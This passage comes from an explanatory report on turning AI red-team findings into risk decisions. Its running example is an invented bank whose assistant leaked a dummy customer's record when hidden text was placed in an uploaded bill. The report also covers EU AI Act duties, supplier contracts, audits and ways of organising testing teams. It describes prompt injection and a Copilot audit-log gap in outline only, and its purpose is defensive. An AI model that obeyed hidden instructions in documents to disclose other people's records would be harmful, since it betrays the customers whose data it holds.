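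The right retest also depends on the repair. The restricted lookup tool is deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input, so conventional security tests still work on it. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues that such tests fail when testers apply them to AI, but here the tester can bypass the model, log in as an ordinary customer and request another customer's record directly from the tool. If the tool refuses on every route into it, that is stronger evidence about the permission than thousands of conversations with the assistant. The 1,500 attempts are still worth running, because they might reveal another route to customer data, such as a stored conversation that contains a second customer's details. If the repair is a filter, there is no such direct test, and the bank has to rely on the count.

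The tester should also upload a few hundred legitimate bills, because an assistant that refused every document would pass the security test, and a badly written permission might lock joint account holders out of their own records.

### What a system card says about a deployment

A developer's system card is often the only test evidence a deployer has about the model it rents. The deployer can learn from the card which version the developer tested, which attacks the developer tried, how often they succeeded and which safeguards were on. This helps the deployer compare suppliers and choose attacks for its own tests.

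The bank cannot tell from the card whether its own assistant is safe, because results can differ widely between settings, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. If the bank uses the model through a cloud service, the filters around it may also differ from those in the developer's tests.

The bank could put the card's results in its register as background, but the leak rate in the entry should come from tests of the assistant. A low success rate in the card is a reason to expect a good result from those tests, but it does not justify running fewer of them.

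### When the model changes without notice

A system card describes a model at one point in time. The bank can request a fixed version instead of a name that always points to the newest one, but suppliers can still change their filters and eventually retire old versions.

The bank's nightly tests would catch some of these changes. If an update raised the leak rate to 0.57%, the most the bank can tolerate, 200 attempts would produce at least one leak on about 68% of nights, and almost certainly at least one over a week. The bank would then know that something had changed, although it might need the supplier to explain what.

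The choice of repair affects how much a model update matters. An update could reopen the leak if the bank relies on the model to ignore hidden instructions, but not if the lookup tool is unable to return another customer's record. An update could still cause wrong fee answers, so the bank should rerun its fee questions every night as well.

### Vouching for a supplier

Deployers often have to reassure customers about systems they cannot inspect. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose organisations used AI in their core business. Ten described having to put "blind faith" in the compliance of third parties. One said their firm could test its own security measures but could not verify a vendor's, even by visiting the data centre, so it could not assure its clients that its AI systems were secure.

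That account comes from one participant, and the other nine may not have faced the same problem with clients. McCormack and colleagues recruited people through their professional networks, and only four of the ten worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity. The others included marketing, product design and customer support staff, who might not see a vendor's test reports even if their company had them. The study is good evidence that experienced staff feel this dependence, but it does not establish how common it is.

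Certificates did not fully reassure the participants either. Some described auditors discussing their findings with a company before writing the official report, and two said auditors faced financial pressure to approve compliance.

A larger survey suggests that many companies do without evidence altogether. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Cobalt's finding that 86% of organisations deploy vendor tools without proof of security testing, although 75% rank third-party software as a top risk. The 86% covers software in general and may include companies that do this with only some of their tools. In Cobalt's survey a year earlier, 82% of firms said customers or regulators required them to provide assurance about the security of their software (*Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, Cobalt, 2025). Many firms must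 therefore be giving assurances they have not received from their own suppliers.

### Contract terms on testing and notice

Cobalt advises companies to ask suppliers for evidence of their testing, and to write responsibilities for security and incident response into contracts. For the bank's assistant, useful terms would include:

- permission to attack the service at an agreed volume, so that the supplier does not suspend the account when 1,500 hostile documents arrive
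- test results that state the model version, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the number of successes
- 30 days' notice before the supplier changes or retires a model version or alters its filters
- prompt notice of any flaw or incident that could affect the bank, and a deadline for responding to flaws that the bank reports

A supplier could reasonably object to the notice period because it may need to fix a dangerous vulnerability the same day. The contract can allow emergency changes without advance notice if the supplier tells the bank immediately, so that the bank can rerun its blocking tests.

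Small deployers will often have to accept a supplier's standard terms, but they can still test their own systems, limit the data the model can access and choose a supplier that offers fixed model versions. A contract can help a bank find out about a leak sooner and recover some of its costs, but it cannot keep a customer's address private.

Some deployers have two suppliers. Kroll describes a retailer that hired another company to build a chatbot connected to its customer database. The builder can restrict what the chatbot reads from that database, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. The retailer needs to know which supplier will respond to each kind of finding, or each supplier may wait for the other to act.

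### When an incident reopens a register entry

Suppose the repair passes its retest and uploads go live in December. The register entry now gives a leak rate of at most 0.2% and assumes 20 attack campaigns a year, so the expected loss is at most about £9,500. The entry should list the events that would reopen it before the next review date, such as a confirmed leak, a failed nightly test, a warning from the supplier or a sharp rise in attempted attacks.

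By March, the logs show 15 campaigns, none of them successful. At that pace the bank would face 60 a year, and the expected loss could be as high as £28,600, above its limit of £25,000. The guess about how often attackers would try looks wrong, so the owner reopens the entry. The tester might settle the matter at little cost by running another 1,500 attempts. If none produces a leak, the total of 3,000 clean attempts would support a rate of 0.1% or less, and the expected loss would fall to about £14,600 at most.

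If the bank had relied on its output check, one real leak would fit its estimate of about two successful attacks a year. If it had restricted the lookup tool instead, even one leak would show that data had reached the model by a route nobody had listed. The bank should then switch uploads off, save the document and the conversation, and record the versions of the model and the assistant. The tester adds the attack to the nightly set and tries it on the call-centre assistant. Any risk acceptance that relied on the old figures lapses until the people who signed it have seen the new ones.

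Attempted attacks deserve attention before one succeeds. Meiri (2026) writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly study a system's tools and safeguards before they attack, and recommends detecting that activity early. The article is on the site of Akamai, which sells a product for this purpose. Meiri also reports that OWASP used data from real incidents to reorder its list of the main risks, much as the bank would use its logs to revise a rating.

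An organisation can respond only to incidents it recognises. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 19% of organisations said they had experienced a security incident involving AI, and another 18% were not sure. Without logs of what the assistant retrieved and for whom, the bank could easily be unsure whether it had experienced one.

Incidents can also reveal risks that have no entry yet. Of the organisations that reported an incident, 44% cited employees' use of unapproved AI tools and 34% cited prompt injection. Testing the bank's assistant would not detect a manager pasting customer records into a public chatbot, so the bank would need a new entry for that risk, with its own owner.

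## Laws and standards that tie testing to risk management

By December the bank has a test record, a register entry, a signed launch decision and a retest for the leaked account, all made for its own use. EU lawmakers have written rules that would require something similar but have postponed most of those rules. Much of the other guidance on AI testing is voluntary.

### EU duties in force and postponed

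The EU AI Act would cover the bank if it offered the assistant to customers in the EU. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of credit scoring that can deny somebody a loan. An assistant that answers questions about bills and fees is not one of the listed uses. It would probably become high-risk if the bank let it assess who could borrow.

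The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management. The dates below also draw on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

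| Duty | Who it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | In force, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Providers of chatbots such as the bank's | In force since August 2026 |
| Test the most capable general-purpose models adversarially (Article 55) | The developers of those models | In force since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 |
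| Manage risk, secure the system, keep a quality system and monitor use (Articles 9, 15, 17 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The AI Act therefore doesn't yet require the bank to attack its assistant.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 depends more directly on what testers find. It covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the regulation's recitals, it applies to a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. If users get round the safeguards, the provider should fix those safeguards. If a red team can reproduce the images, its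 findings could therefore determine whether the product is legal.

The postponement also means that a high-risk system put on the market before the later start date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. If the bank launches a lending assistant in November 2027 and its testers find a leak the following spring, restricting the lookup tool might count as a significant change, while adding a filter might not. A cautious lawyer could then prefer the filter, although it is the weaker repair, because it would keep the system exempt.

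### What a high-risk provider must do with a test result

If the bank built a lending assistant and ran it under its own name, it would be both the provider and the deployer, and most of the testing duties fall on providers.

The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out the current rule on risk management. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, and at earlier stages as appropriate. They must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. The bank's condition of no leaks in 1,000 attempts is such a threshold, but the bank would not meet the rule if it chose the pass mark after seeing two leaks.

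Of the provisions discussed here, Article 9 comes closest to a legal duty to fix the problems found in testing. Under Article 9, the purpose of testing is to find the most suitable measures against the risk, and the remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Providers must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. They must then add controls for what they cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the leaked account, the bank would have to consider restricting the lookup tool before it relied on a filter, and a written warning to staff could not replace either.

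But the Act gives no figure for an acceptable risk, and the provider is the first to judge what is acceptable. Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the bank's £25,000 limit applies to its own losses. With the output check in place, the expected loss was within that limit, but about two customers a year would still have had their personal details disclosed. A lending assistant would need a separate limit on harm to customers.

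The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must deal with poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection fits this description, though Article 15 doesn't mention it.

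Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on cybersecurity. Article 15 does not specify a particular attack test, but a provider that had never attacked its own system would find it hard to show that the system resists attack. A lawyer might argue that a customer with a valid login is not an "unauthorised" party. That defence seems weak because the login doesn't authorise the customer to read another person's account, but the wording does not settle the point.

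### A deployer's duty to act without a duty to test

Companies that use somebody else's high-risk system have lighter duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs, but does not require them to test it.

If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. A serious test finding could easily be such a reason.

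Article 26 requires deployers to act on problems but not to test before use, which gives a deployer worried about the results an incentive not to test. A lender that runs test attacks on its supplier's credit-scoring tool may find something that forces it to switch the tool off, while one that runs no tests can keep using it until a customer complains. The incentive is limited because the deployer still has to monitor the system and other laws penalise poor security. Still, Article 26 would link testing to risk management more firmly if it also required deployers to test before use.

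The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes smaller companies that spend weeks deciding whether they are providers or deployers and then stop. They will also need evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system, and how they escalate problems. The article was written before the start date was postponed, but its advice still holds.

### Adversarial testing of the most capable models

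Article 55 is the only one of these provisions that explicitly requires adversarial testing. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must run and document these tests to identify and mitigate that risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Systemic risk means large-scale harm from a model's most advanced capabilities, for example to public health or security. A leak from one bank's records is far below that level, so a provider could comply fully with Article 55 without learning anything about the bank's lookup tool.

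A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the duty. Signatories promise to decide in advance which systemic risks they will accept, to evaluate their models against those criteria and not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The code therefore requires a bad result to change the decision, but developers write the criteria themselves, as they do in their own safety frameworks. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show that they comply by other adequate means.

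A developer gains a legal presumption of compliance only by following harmonised standards, not by signing the code. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested such standards for general-purpose models.

### Voluntary frameworks

Outside the EU AI Act, organisations mostly choose which AI testing rules to follow, though a customer may later require specific ones by contract.

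| Document | Who it is for | Testing it asks for | What should happen to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Any organisation that designs, develops or uses AI | Evaluate and record the system's security and resilience | Decide whether to proceed, then rank the risks and plan responses |
| NIST's generative AI profile (2024) | The same organisations, for generative AI | Red teaming, including for prompt injection | The profile suggests actions but sets no pass mark |
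| NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI (preliminary draft, 2025) | Users of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Security tests and exercises, with suppliers where relevant | Identify improvements from the tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that want a certifiable management system for AI | Verification and validation, with no prescribed attack test | Treat the risk, and have management approve whatever remains |
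| UK code of practice for the cyber security of AI (2025) | Developers and system operators | Security tests before release and before deployment | Developers tell operators about threats they cannot resolve |
| ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard built on the UK code | The same groups | Much the same tests | Much the same response |

The UK code is the most useful of these for the bank. Unlike Article 26, it tells the organisation that runs a system to test it before deployment, with the developer's support. It recommends independent testers with relevant skills. It also says developers should share their test results with operators and treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh tests. If the bank's supplier had adopted the code, the bank could have cited it when it asked for test results and notice of changes.

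Following ETSI's standard, which is based on the UK code, doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, even though ETSI is a recognised European standards body. Only harmonised standards cited in the EU's Official Journal create that presumption.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can certify that a company has a working process for assessing and treating AI risks, but the certificate covers the management system, not each assistant. The bank could hold one while its lookup tool still had access to every account. Ziosi and colleagues add that this standard and similar ones mainly address narrow AI (systems built for one task), because their drafting largely predates general-purpose models. A company certified for a fraud detector may have risk procedures that don't cover instructions hidden in a document.

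They also report that NIST's framework asks organisations to state why they are building a system, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting matter. This information would help testers choose relevant attacks. But describing how people might misuse the system is harder, and most organisations do not do it systematically.

### Bank supervision and data protection

American banking regulators' guidance on model risk no longer clearly covers language models. In April 2026, the regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with a version that covers conventional statistical models, such as those that score loan applicants, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. The new guidance is also not legally binding.

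Banks still have to manage the risks of excluded systems under their general controls. In practice, a bank's model-validation team may have years of experience challenging other people's models but no clear mandate to examine the assistant. The bank would need to assign someone that task in its own policy.

Two older EU laws already apply, whether or not the assistant is high-risk. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, including a process for regularly testing whether the safeguards work. The UK has kept an equivalent rule. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms in the EU since January 2025, requires them to test their technology, rank and fix the problems that tests reveal, and check that they have fully dealt with them.

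That last requirement covers many of the steps between finding a flaw and retesting it. It was not written for language models, and neither law sets an acceptable success rate for prompt injection. Still, a tester who reports a leaked bank record in December 2026 can make a stronger argument from these two laws than from the AI Act.

### A crosswalk for the leaked account

Because so many documents can apply, compliance staff often keep a crosswalk, a table that links each test finding to the relevant clauses. If the bank serves EU customers and has adopted the voluntary documents, its row for the leak could look like this.

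| Finding and evidence | Data protection law | EU AI Act | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | UK code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a bill disclosed a dummy customer's record: two leaks in 1,000 attempts, then none in 1,500 after engineers restricted the lookup tool | GDPR Article 32, security of personal data | Articles 9 and 15 do not apply; check again if the assistant assesses loans | Measure 2.7, security and resilience; Manage 1.3, response to risk | Clause 6.1.3, risk treatment; control A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Principle 9, testing and evaluation |

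Each row should link to the test record, the register entry and the signed decision. The row then supports only the claim that the bank ran a test, repaired a weakness and tested again. An auditor can follow the links to check each step.

The row does not prove that the assistant is safe. It covers one kind of attack, is consistent with a leak rate of up to 0.2% and does not cover wrong answers about overdraft fees. It also does not establish that the bank has met Article 32, because a regulator would ask whether the security of the whole service was appropriate to the risk. Gautam similarly cautions that HackerOne's automated reports are not a regulatory certification and do not guarantee compliance.

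Counting clauses can make the evidence look broader than it is. This row lists six applicable provisions in four documents, all supported by the same single finding. A dashboard might mark all six green even though the bank had tested only uploaded bills. A second column for untested risks would correct that impression, but a crosswalk built only from findings omits tests that were never run.

The clauses can also go out of date. Gautam gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk duties, which was the date before the postponement. A crosswalk that still used it would be wrong by sixteen months for a credit-scoring system. Each row therefore needs the version of the rule and the date somebody last checked it.

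### What an auditor can check

Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate applies only to the session in which it was measured and may not be reproducible for an audit. They suggest running the test several times to get a rough benchmark.

The bank's October test shows how large the variation can be. If the true leak rate were exactly 0.2% and an auditor repeated all 1,000 attempts on the same version, the chance of seeing two leaks again would be only about 27%. A different count would not mean that the tester had made a mistake or invented the result. The auditor should read the saved inputs and replies, confirm that two replies contain the dummy record, and ask whether the new count is plausible given the old one.

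This works only if the bank keeps its logs and test transcripts. Article 26 requires the logs of a high-risk system to be kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so an auditor who visits once a year could find that half the year's logs have been deleted. Banks under EU financial rules must keep such logs with their other regulatory records, which may mean keeping them longer. The bank's assistant is outside the high-risk rules, but the bank should keep the test transcripts for at least as long as any decision that relies on them remains in effect.

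### Do the rules create one file?

Supporters of regulation argue that it will bring testers and governance staff together because both must contribute to a single body of evidence. The text of the EU AI Act supports this claim, since it requires documentation that a provider's privacy office could not complete alone. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires providers of high-risk systems to document one quality management system, which must include testing procedures and their frequency, the risk management system, record-keeping arrangements, and a framework of responsibilities for managers and other staff.

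A 2025 draft of the standard for Article 17 of the EU AI Act also ties testing to risk management. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft made top management responsible and put risk management, validation and change control into one auditable framework. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes it as turning the article into controls that organisations can implement and audit. Once the final version is cited in the Official Journal, following it would bring a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

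Banks would face less of this pressure. Under Article 17, a bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance is treated as meeting most of the quality-system duty. It must still have the risk management system, monitoring after launch and incident reporting. The bank may combine these with its existing procedures but does not have to, so the security team's test procedures could stay in a separate system.

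Outside checks will also be rarer than the word "audit" suggests. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, an independent assessor examines both the quality system and the technical documentation, and would notice any inconsistencies between them. But the European Parliament and Council note that, among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need such an assessor. Credit scoring is also on that list, so a bank would assess its own lending assistant.

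NIST's voluntary framework asks organisations to evaluate security, but the IANS figures imply that at least 45% of the organisations surveyed were aligning their work with it without using AI red teaming. Some of these organisations may have used other security tests or had little AI to attack. Even so, adopting a framework does not guarantee that anyone runs adversarial tests, let alone that testers talk to the risk staff.

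A binding law may work better than a voluntary standard, because a missing test report would then have consequences. Nobody can measure this effect yet because the legal duties have not begun. The rules can make it harder to leave a test result out of the risk file, but they cannot ensure that the person who signs the file has understood it. A consultant could compile a complete file from several departments' documents in the week before an inspection.

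### Do the rules narrow the testing?

The opposite worry is that testers will look only for what an auditor checks. The Chinese red teams that worked through regulators' keyword lists show that this can happen. The EU Act contains no comparable list of attacks, but others have begun to turn its broad language into checklists for staff.

*Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists yes-or-no checks for demonstrating compliance. One check is whether reports of robustness tests "have been completed and recorded". A company could answer yes after ten weak tests, but the check is still useful because a company that has to answer no has found a serious gap. The checklist's existence is also not evidence that companies test less than before.

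The presumption of conformity may be a stronger pressure to concentrate testing on what a standard lists. A provider gets legal protection for doing the listed work, but any further testing adds only information, some of it unwelcome. A manager with a fixed testing budget therefore has a reason to spend it on the listed items. The effect would be strongest for a security standard that prescribed particular attacks, and weaker for the quality-management standard, which concerns procedures.

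Most companies, though, do little testing that a rule could narrow. Most of the organisations IANS surveyed had never attacked their own AI systems, so even a short list of compulsory tests would make them test more. A rule is most likely to narrow testing at companies that already have skilled testers who choose their own attacks. No available study compares what such testers tried before and after a rule took effect.

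Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, and to keep reviewing the risks throughout the system's life. A bank that tested its lending assistant only against last year's list of attacks would have to explain why it could not have foreseen one that security researchers had already published.

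## Ways of organising a joint programme

A law can require a company to keep test results in its risk file, but the company still has to decide who chooses the tests, who rates the findings and who can stop a launch. Companies can arrange this in four main ways, and large ones can mix them.

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope of tests | Who rates a finding | Who decides on release | Most likely failure |
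|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee that reviews uses | The product team, in answer to the committee's questions | The product team, with the committee's agreement | The committee | Long waits, and summaries that leave out the test conditions |
| A security-led programme | Governance staff rank the harms, and testers choose the attacks | Testers | The product owner, on the security chief's advice | Behaviour failures get low ratings |
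| A central AI risk office with its own testers | The office | The office | The head of the office | Too few testers, and nobody to challenge them |
| Separate teams with one record and one gate | Testers and risk staff together | Testers rate the attack, and risk staff rate the harm | A named executive outside the product team | Nobody maintains the record or settles disputes |

The failures in the last column are inferences from how each arrangement works, with some support from the cases below.

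### A committee that reviews uses

At the invented bank, the committee would include people from security, privacy, risk, legal and digital banking. The head of digital banking submits the assistant for review, and the committee asks for a security test. The tester sends the report on the leaked account to the head of digital banking, who summarises it for the committee. Unless the tester also attends, the person who most wants to launch the assistant therefore decides how to describe the leak to the committee.

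Committees cannot review every use, so organisations sort uses by risk. Under NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, approves the risk assessment for models at the highest risk level. A business unit leader approves the assessment for models one level down. That leader probably has a commercial interest in the release, so if staff place a model one level lower, it loses its independent reviewer.

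The Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts its projects with a classification tree, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*. Its three questions are whether the project uses personal data, whether it responds live or processes data in batches, and whether a person has to oversee it. The answers together determine the project's risk level and controls. The invented bank's assistant would presumably rank high, since it handles personal data live with no human check. But the tree has no question about whether a stranger can put text in front of the model, which the leak depended on. The description comes from interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held with executives, so it explains the design but doesn't show how well it works.

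AWS's interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations also show how committees can fail. Some organisations still used reviews designed for six-month projects on work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, so the committee doesn't know about their systems and cannot order tests of them.

### A security-led programme

NVIDIA describes its AI red team as part of information security. Governance, risk and compliance form the top level and set the requirements that technical teams implement. The red team's assessments include harm and abuse scenarios that are unfamiliar to many security practitioners, and it can lend its tools and expertise to ethics staff. NVIDIA's own account does not show how often a requirement changes what the red team tests.

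In the bank's version, the privacy office and risk staff rank the possible harms and put disclosure of account data first. The tester designs attacks that could cause it, including the hidden text in a bill. When an attack works, the tester files and rates it in the engineering ticket system, so engineers can start a repair the same day.

This arrangement works less well for behaviour failures. A misquoted overdraft fee, for example, would score zero on CVSS, so it could sit at the bottom of the queue. The security chief may also have no power to stop the launch.

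### A central AI risk office

A central office would employ both the tester and the policy staff. The tester would report the leak to a policy colleague, who would rate it and enter it in the register. The head of the office would then decide on the launch. This arrangement has the fewest handovers, but it can easily run short of testers. Suppose the bank has 60 AI systems, each needs two full tests a year, and a test takes one tester two weeks. Four testers who each work 46 weeks a year could complete only 92 of the 120 tests.

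The British government has a partial version of a joint programme. AISI tests systems for other public bodies, including a chatbot that answers the public's questions from official guidance. *GOV.UK Chat*, a record that the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) published in October 2025, names a senior owner and lists the privacy and security assessments that staff had completed the month before. It also sets out the main risks and the measures against them. For jailbreaks, it cites tests by AISI and a separate IT health check. Both found the chatbot resilient overall, with no guarantee that every jailbreak would fail. The trial was open to at most 2,000 users for four weeks.

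The Government Digital Service (2024), which runs GOV.UK Chat, wrote that earlier tests had already led it to strengthen the chatbot's guardrails. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that red teams, content designers and lawyers advised on two of these guardrails, one that blocks unsuitable questions and one that checks answers. In May 2026 the service began opening the chatbot to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app.

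This is a rare public account of a deployer that tested a system, changed it and then widened access. But all of it comes from inside government, and it includes no count of attempts or success rate. To explain the wider release, the service cited evidence that the chatbot saves time and gives helpful information, but did not name a safety result that would have stopped it.

An American case has better independent evidence. Two AI teams at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large health service, supported staff who used general-purpose chat tools for clinical work. The department's inspector general reported in January 2026 that the teams worked together informally and had not coordinated with the department's patient safety centre when they introduced the tools (VA OIG, 2026). The health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI.

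VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) found that staff had no way to label notes written with AI. Investigators therefore could not easily trace a pattern of errors to a chat tool. The teams supported clinical use with tip sheets and presentations, which may have given them a stake in adoption. A central AI team that promotes a tool is badly placed to be the only group looking for its faults.

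After the January memorandum, the VA increased communication between the AI teams and the patient safety centre, and began work on a way to report AI-related events through its existing system. The inspectors had identified a risk to patients, not evidence that the tools had injured anyone. They plan to check whether the changes last.

### Separate teams with one record and one gate

The bank could also keep its current reporting lines. The tester still reports to the CISO and the risk officer to the chief risk officer, but both work on the same entry. The tester records the hidden text, the configuration and the number of leaks, and the risk officer adds the harm and the expected loss. The chief risk officer reads both parts at the release gate. If the tester and the risk officer disagree about the rating, the entry could stay open until launch day, so the bank needs a tie-break rule. For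 example, the higher rating could stand until the chief risk officer decides, within five working days.

Microsoft comes closest to this arrangement, although it also has a council of senior executives that meets quarterly. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company links its catalogue of AI risks to the severity scale it uses for reported flaws. It is also developing internal tools that let product, governance and leadership teams see risk assessments, attack tests and incident data together.

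Microsoft describes a joint process for reviewing and testing Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for a user. Because Cowork acts on its own, it needed a "Sensitive Use" review, which Microsoft requires for high-impact AI. The review team and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified the main risks, including prompt injection. The product team then built the tests and safeguards. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's first instruction already gave permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and generally in June.

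Microsoft writes that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no rates, so readers cannot tell how much risk remained. Its account of an image generator is more specific. Testers found that requests such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children even though the request did not mention them. In response to this behaviour finding, the team made the child-safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless images.

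The company supported nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. These figures do not show how many releases the reviews delayed or changed.

Outside researchers have found at least one serious gap, through which an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft fixed the flaw, searched more than 90 million other log entries and reported no evidence of harm to customers. A flaw in the log is especially awkward for a governance team, which would normally use the log to check everything else.

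### The smallest workable version

A firm with 200 employees and a few AI tools will not have a red team, but it can still connect findings to decisions with one inventory, one intake form, one severity scale, a named owner for each system and a monthly review of open findings.

The inventory should list uses as well as products. The VA classified a specialised tool for clinical notes as high-impact, which required tests before launch and human oversight. It did not classify its general chat tools that way, although staff used them for similar notes. Leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. VA OIG found that 79 of the 135 prompts in one shared library were clinical. An inventory entry with only the description "general-purpose chat tool" would not have shown this clinical use.

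The intake form can fit on a page. Microsoft asks its own staff a small set of factual questions and routes each project automatically to the relevant requirements. A small firm could ask:

- What data can the system read, and what can it change or send?
- Who can put text in front of the model, including through documents and emails?
- Who relies on its answers, and does anyone check them first?
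- Which supplier and model version does it use?

The second question would have pointed to the bank's leak before anyone ran a test.

The severity scale should cover security and behaviour failures together and specify an action for each level. Otherwise staff will argue about labels, as the bank's testers and risk staff could over "Critical" and "Medium".

| Level | Security example | Behaviour example | Required action |
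|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A customer can read another customer's record | The assistant encourages a customer to hurt themselves | Switch the feature off until a retest succeeds |
| High | An attacker can make the assistant give out a false phone number | The assistant misquotes a fee | Repair before launch, or sign an acceptance for up to 90 days |
| Medium | An attack gets past a filter but reaches no data | The assistant often fails to answer a common question | Repair within 90 days |
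| Low | A user can make the assistant reveal harmless standing instructions | The tone is wrong | Track it |

Deloitte recommends a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each significant AI use. It also recommends mapping who may approve, pause or restrict that use. A small firm may not have three suitable people, but it should at least name one accountable owner and a second person, outside the product team, who can switch the system off.

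At the monthly review, the owner, an engineer and someone from compliance go through every open finding and decide whether to repair it, accept it or withdraw the feature. The meeting needs a fixed invitation list because an informal one could easily leave out legal, compliance and risk staff. In Deloitte's survey of 662 senior technology leaders at large organisations, only 11% called these staff critical to achieving their objectives. Critical findings need a faster process, because one that arrives the day after a review would otherwise wait a month.

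Somebody still has to run the tests. The firm can hire a contractor before a major launch and have an engineer repeat the successful attacks after each change. The bank's six steps would then fall to these people:

| Step | At the bank | At a firm without a red team |
|---|---|---|
| Record the finding | Security tester | Contractor, or the employee who noticed the problem |
| Rate it | Tester for the attack, risk officer for the harm | System owner and compliance lead together |
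| Enter it in the register | Risk officer | Compliance lead |
| Decide on the launch | Chief risk officer; the head of digital banking also signs any acceptance | A director who does not run the product |
| Repair and retest | Engineers repair, and the tester retests | Engineer or supplier repairs, and the contractor retests |
| Keep the evidence | Compliance function | Compliance lead |

The compliance lead at the small firm has three of the six jobs, so a deputy should know where the records are. The firm should also pay for the retest in the original contract, or it may skip that step once the contractor has left.

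### Who should do the testing

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and that the two kinds of team should merge. Attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether that is the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of them does not behave like a real attacker. They cite a review of published research in which none of the 69 papers on cyber red teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported scanning a system for weaknesses. Published papers may differ from what working teams do.

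Those who disagree think that software and AI are fundamentally different, so they want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate reward schemes for people who find them. They think that forcing AI testing into cybersecurity structures would slow the testing down while the technology is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that components which are safe individually can still be vulnerable in combination. The bank's leak, which needed two weaknesses at once, supports their point.

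Their argument is weaker for harm that involves no attacker. Microsoft gives an example from Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. A user who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could change which answer is safe. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. A penetration tester could send thousands of hostile prompts without noticing that the assistant did not ask about travel.

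The two sides disagree mainly about who should be in charge, and less about expertise. Sinha and colleagues themselves want red teams to consult outside specialists and to provide recovery services for testers who see disturbing material. At the bank, security testers should attack the assistant, while staff who advise customers in debt should write the fee questions and judge the answers. The two groups should work together on attacks that cause bad advice. They could do this as a merged team, or as separate teams with a shared record and some joint sessions.

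### Whether joint programmes cost testers their independence

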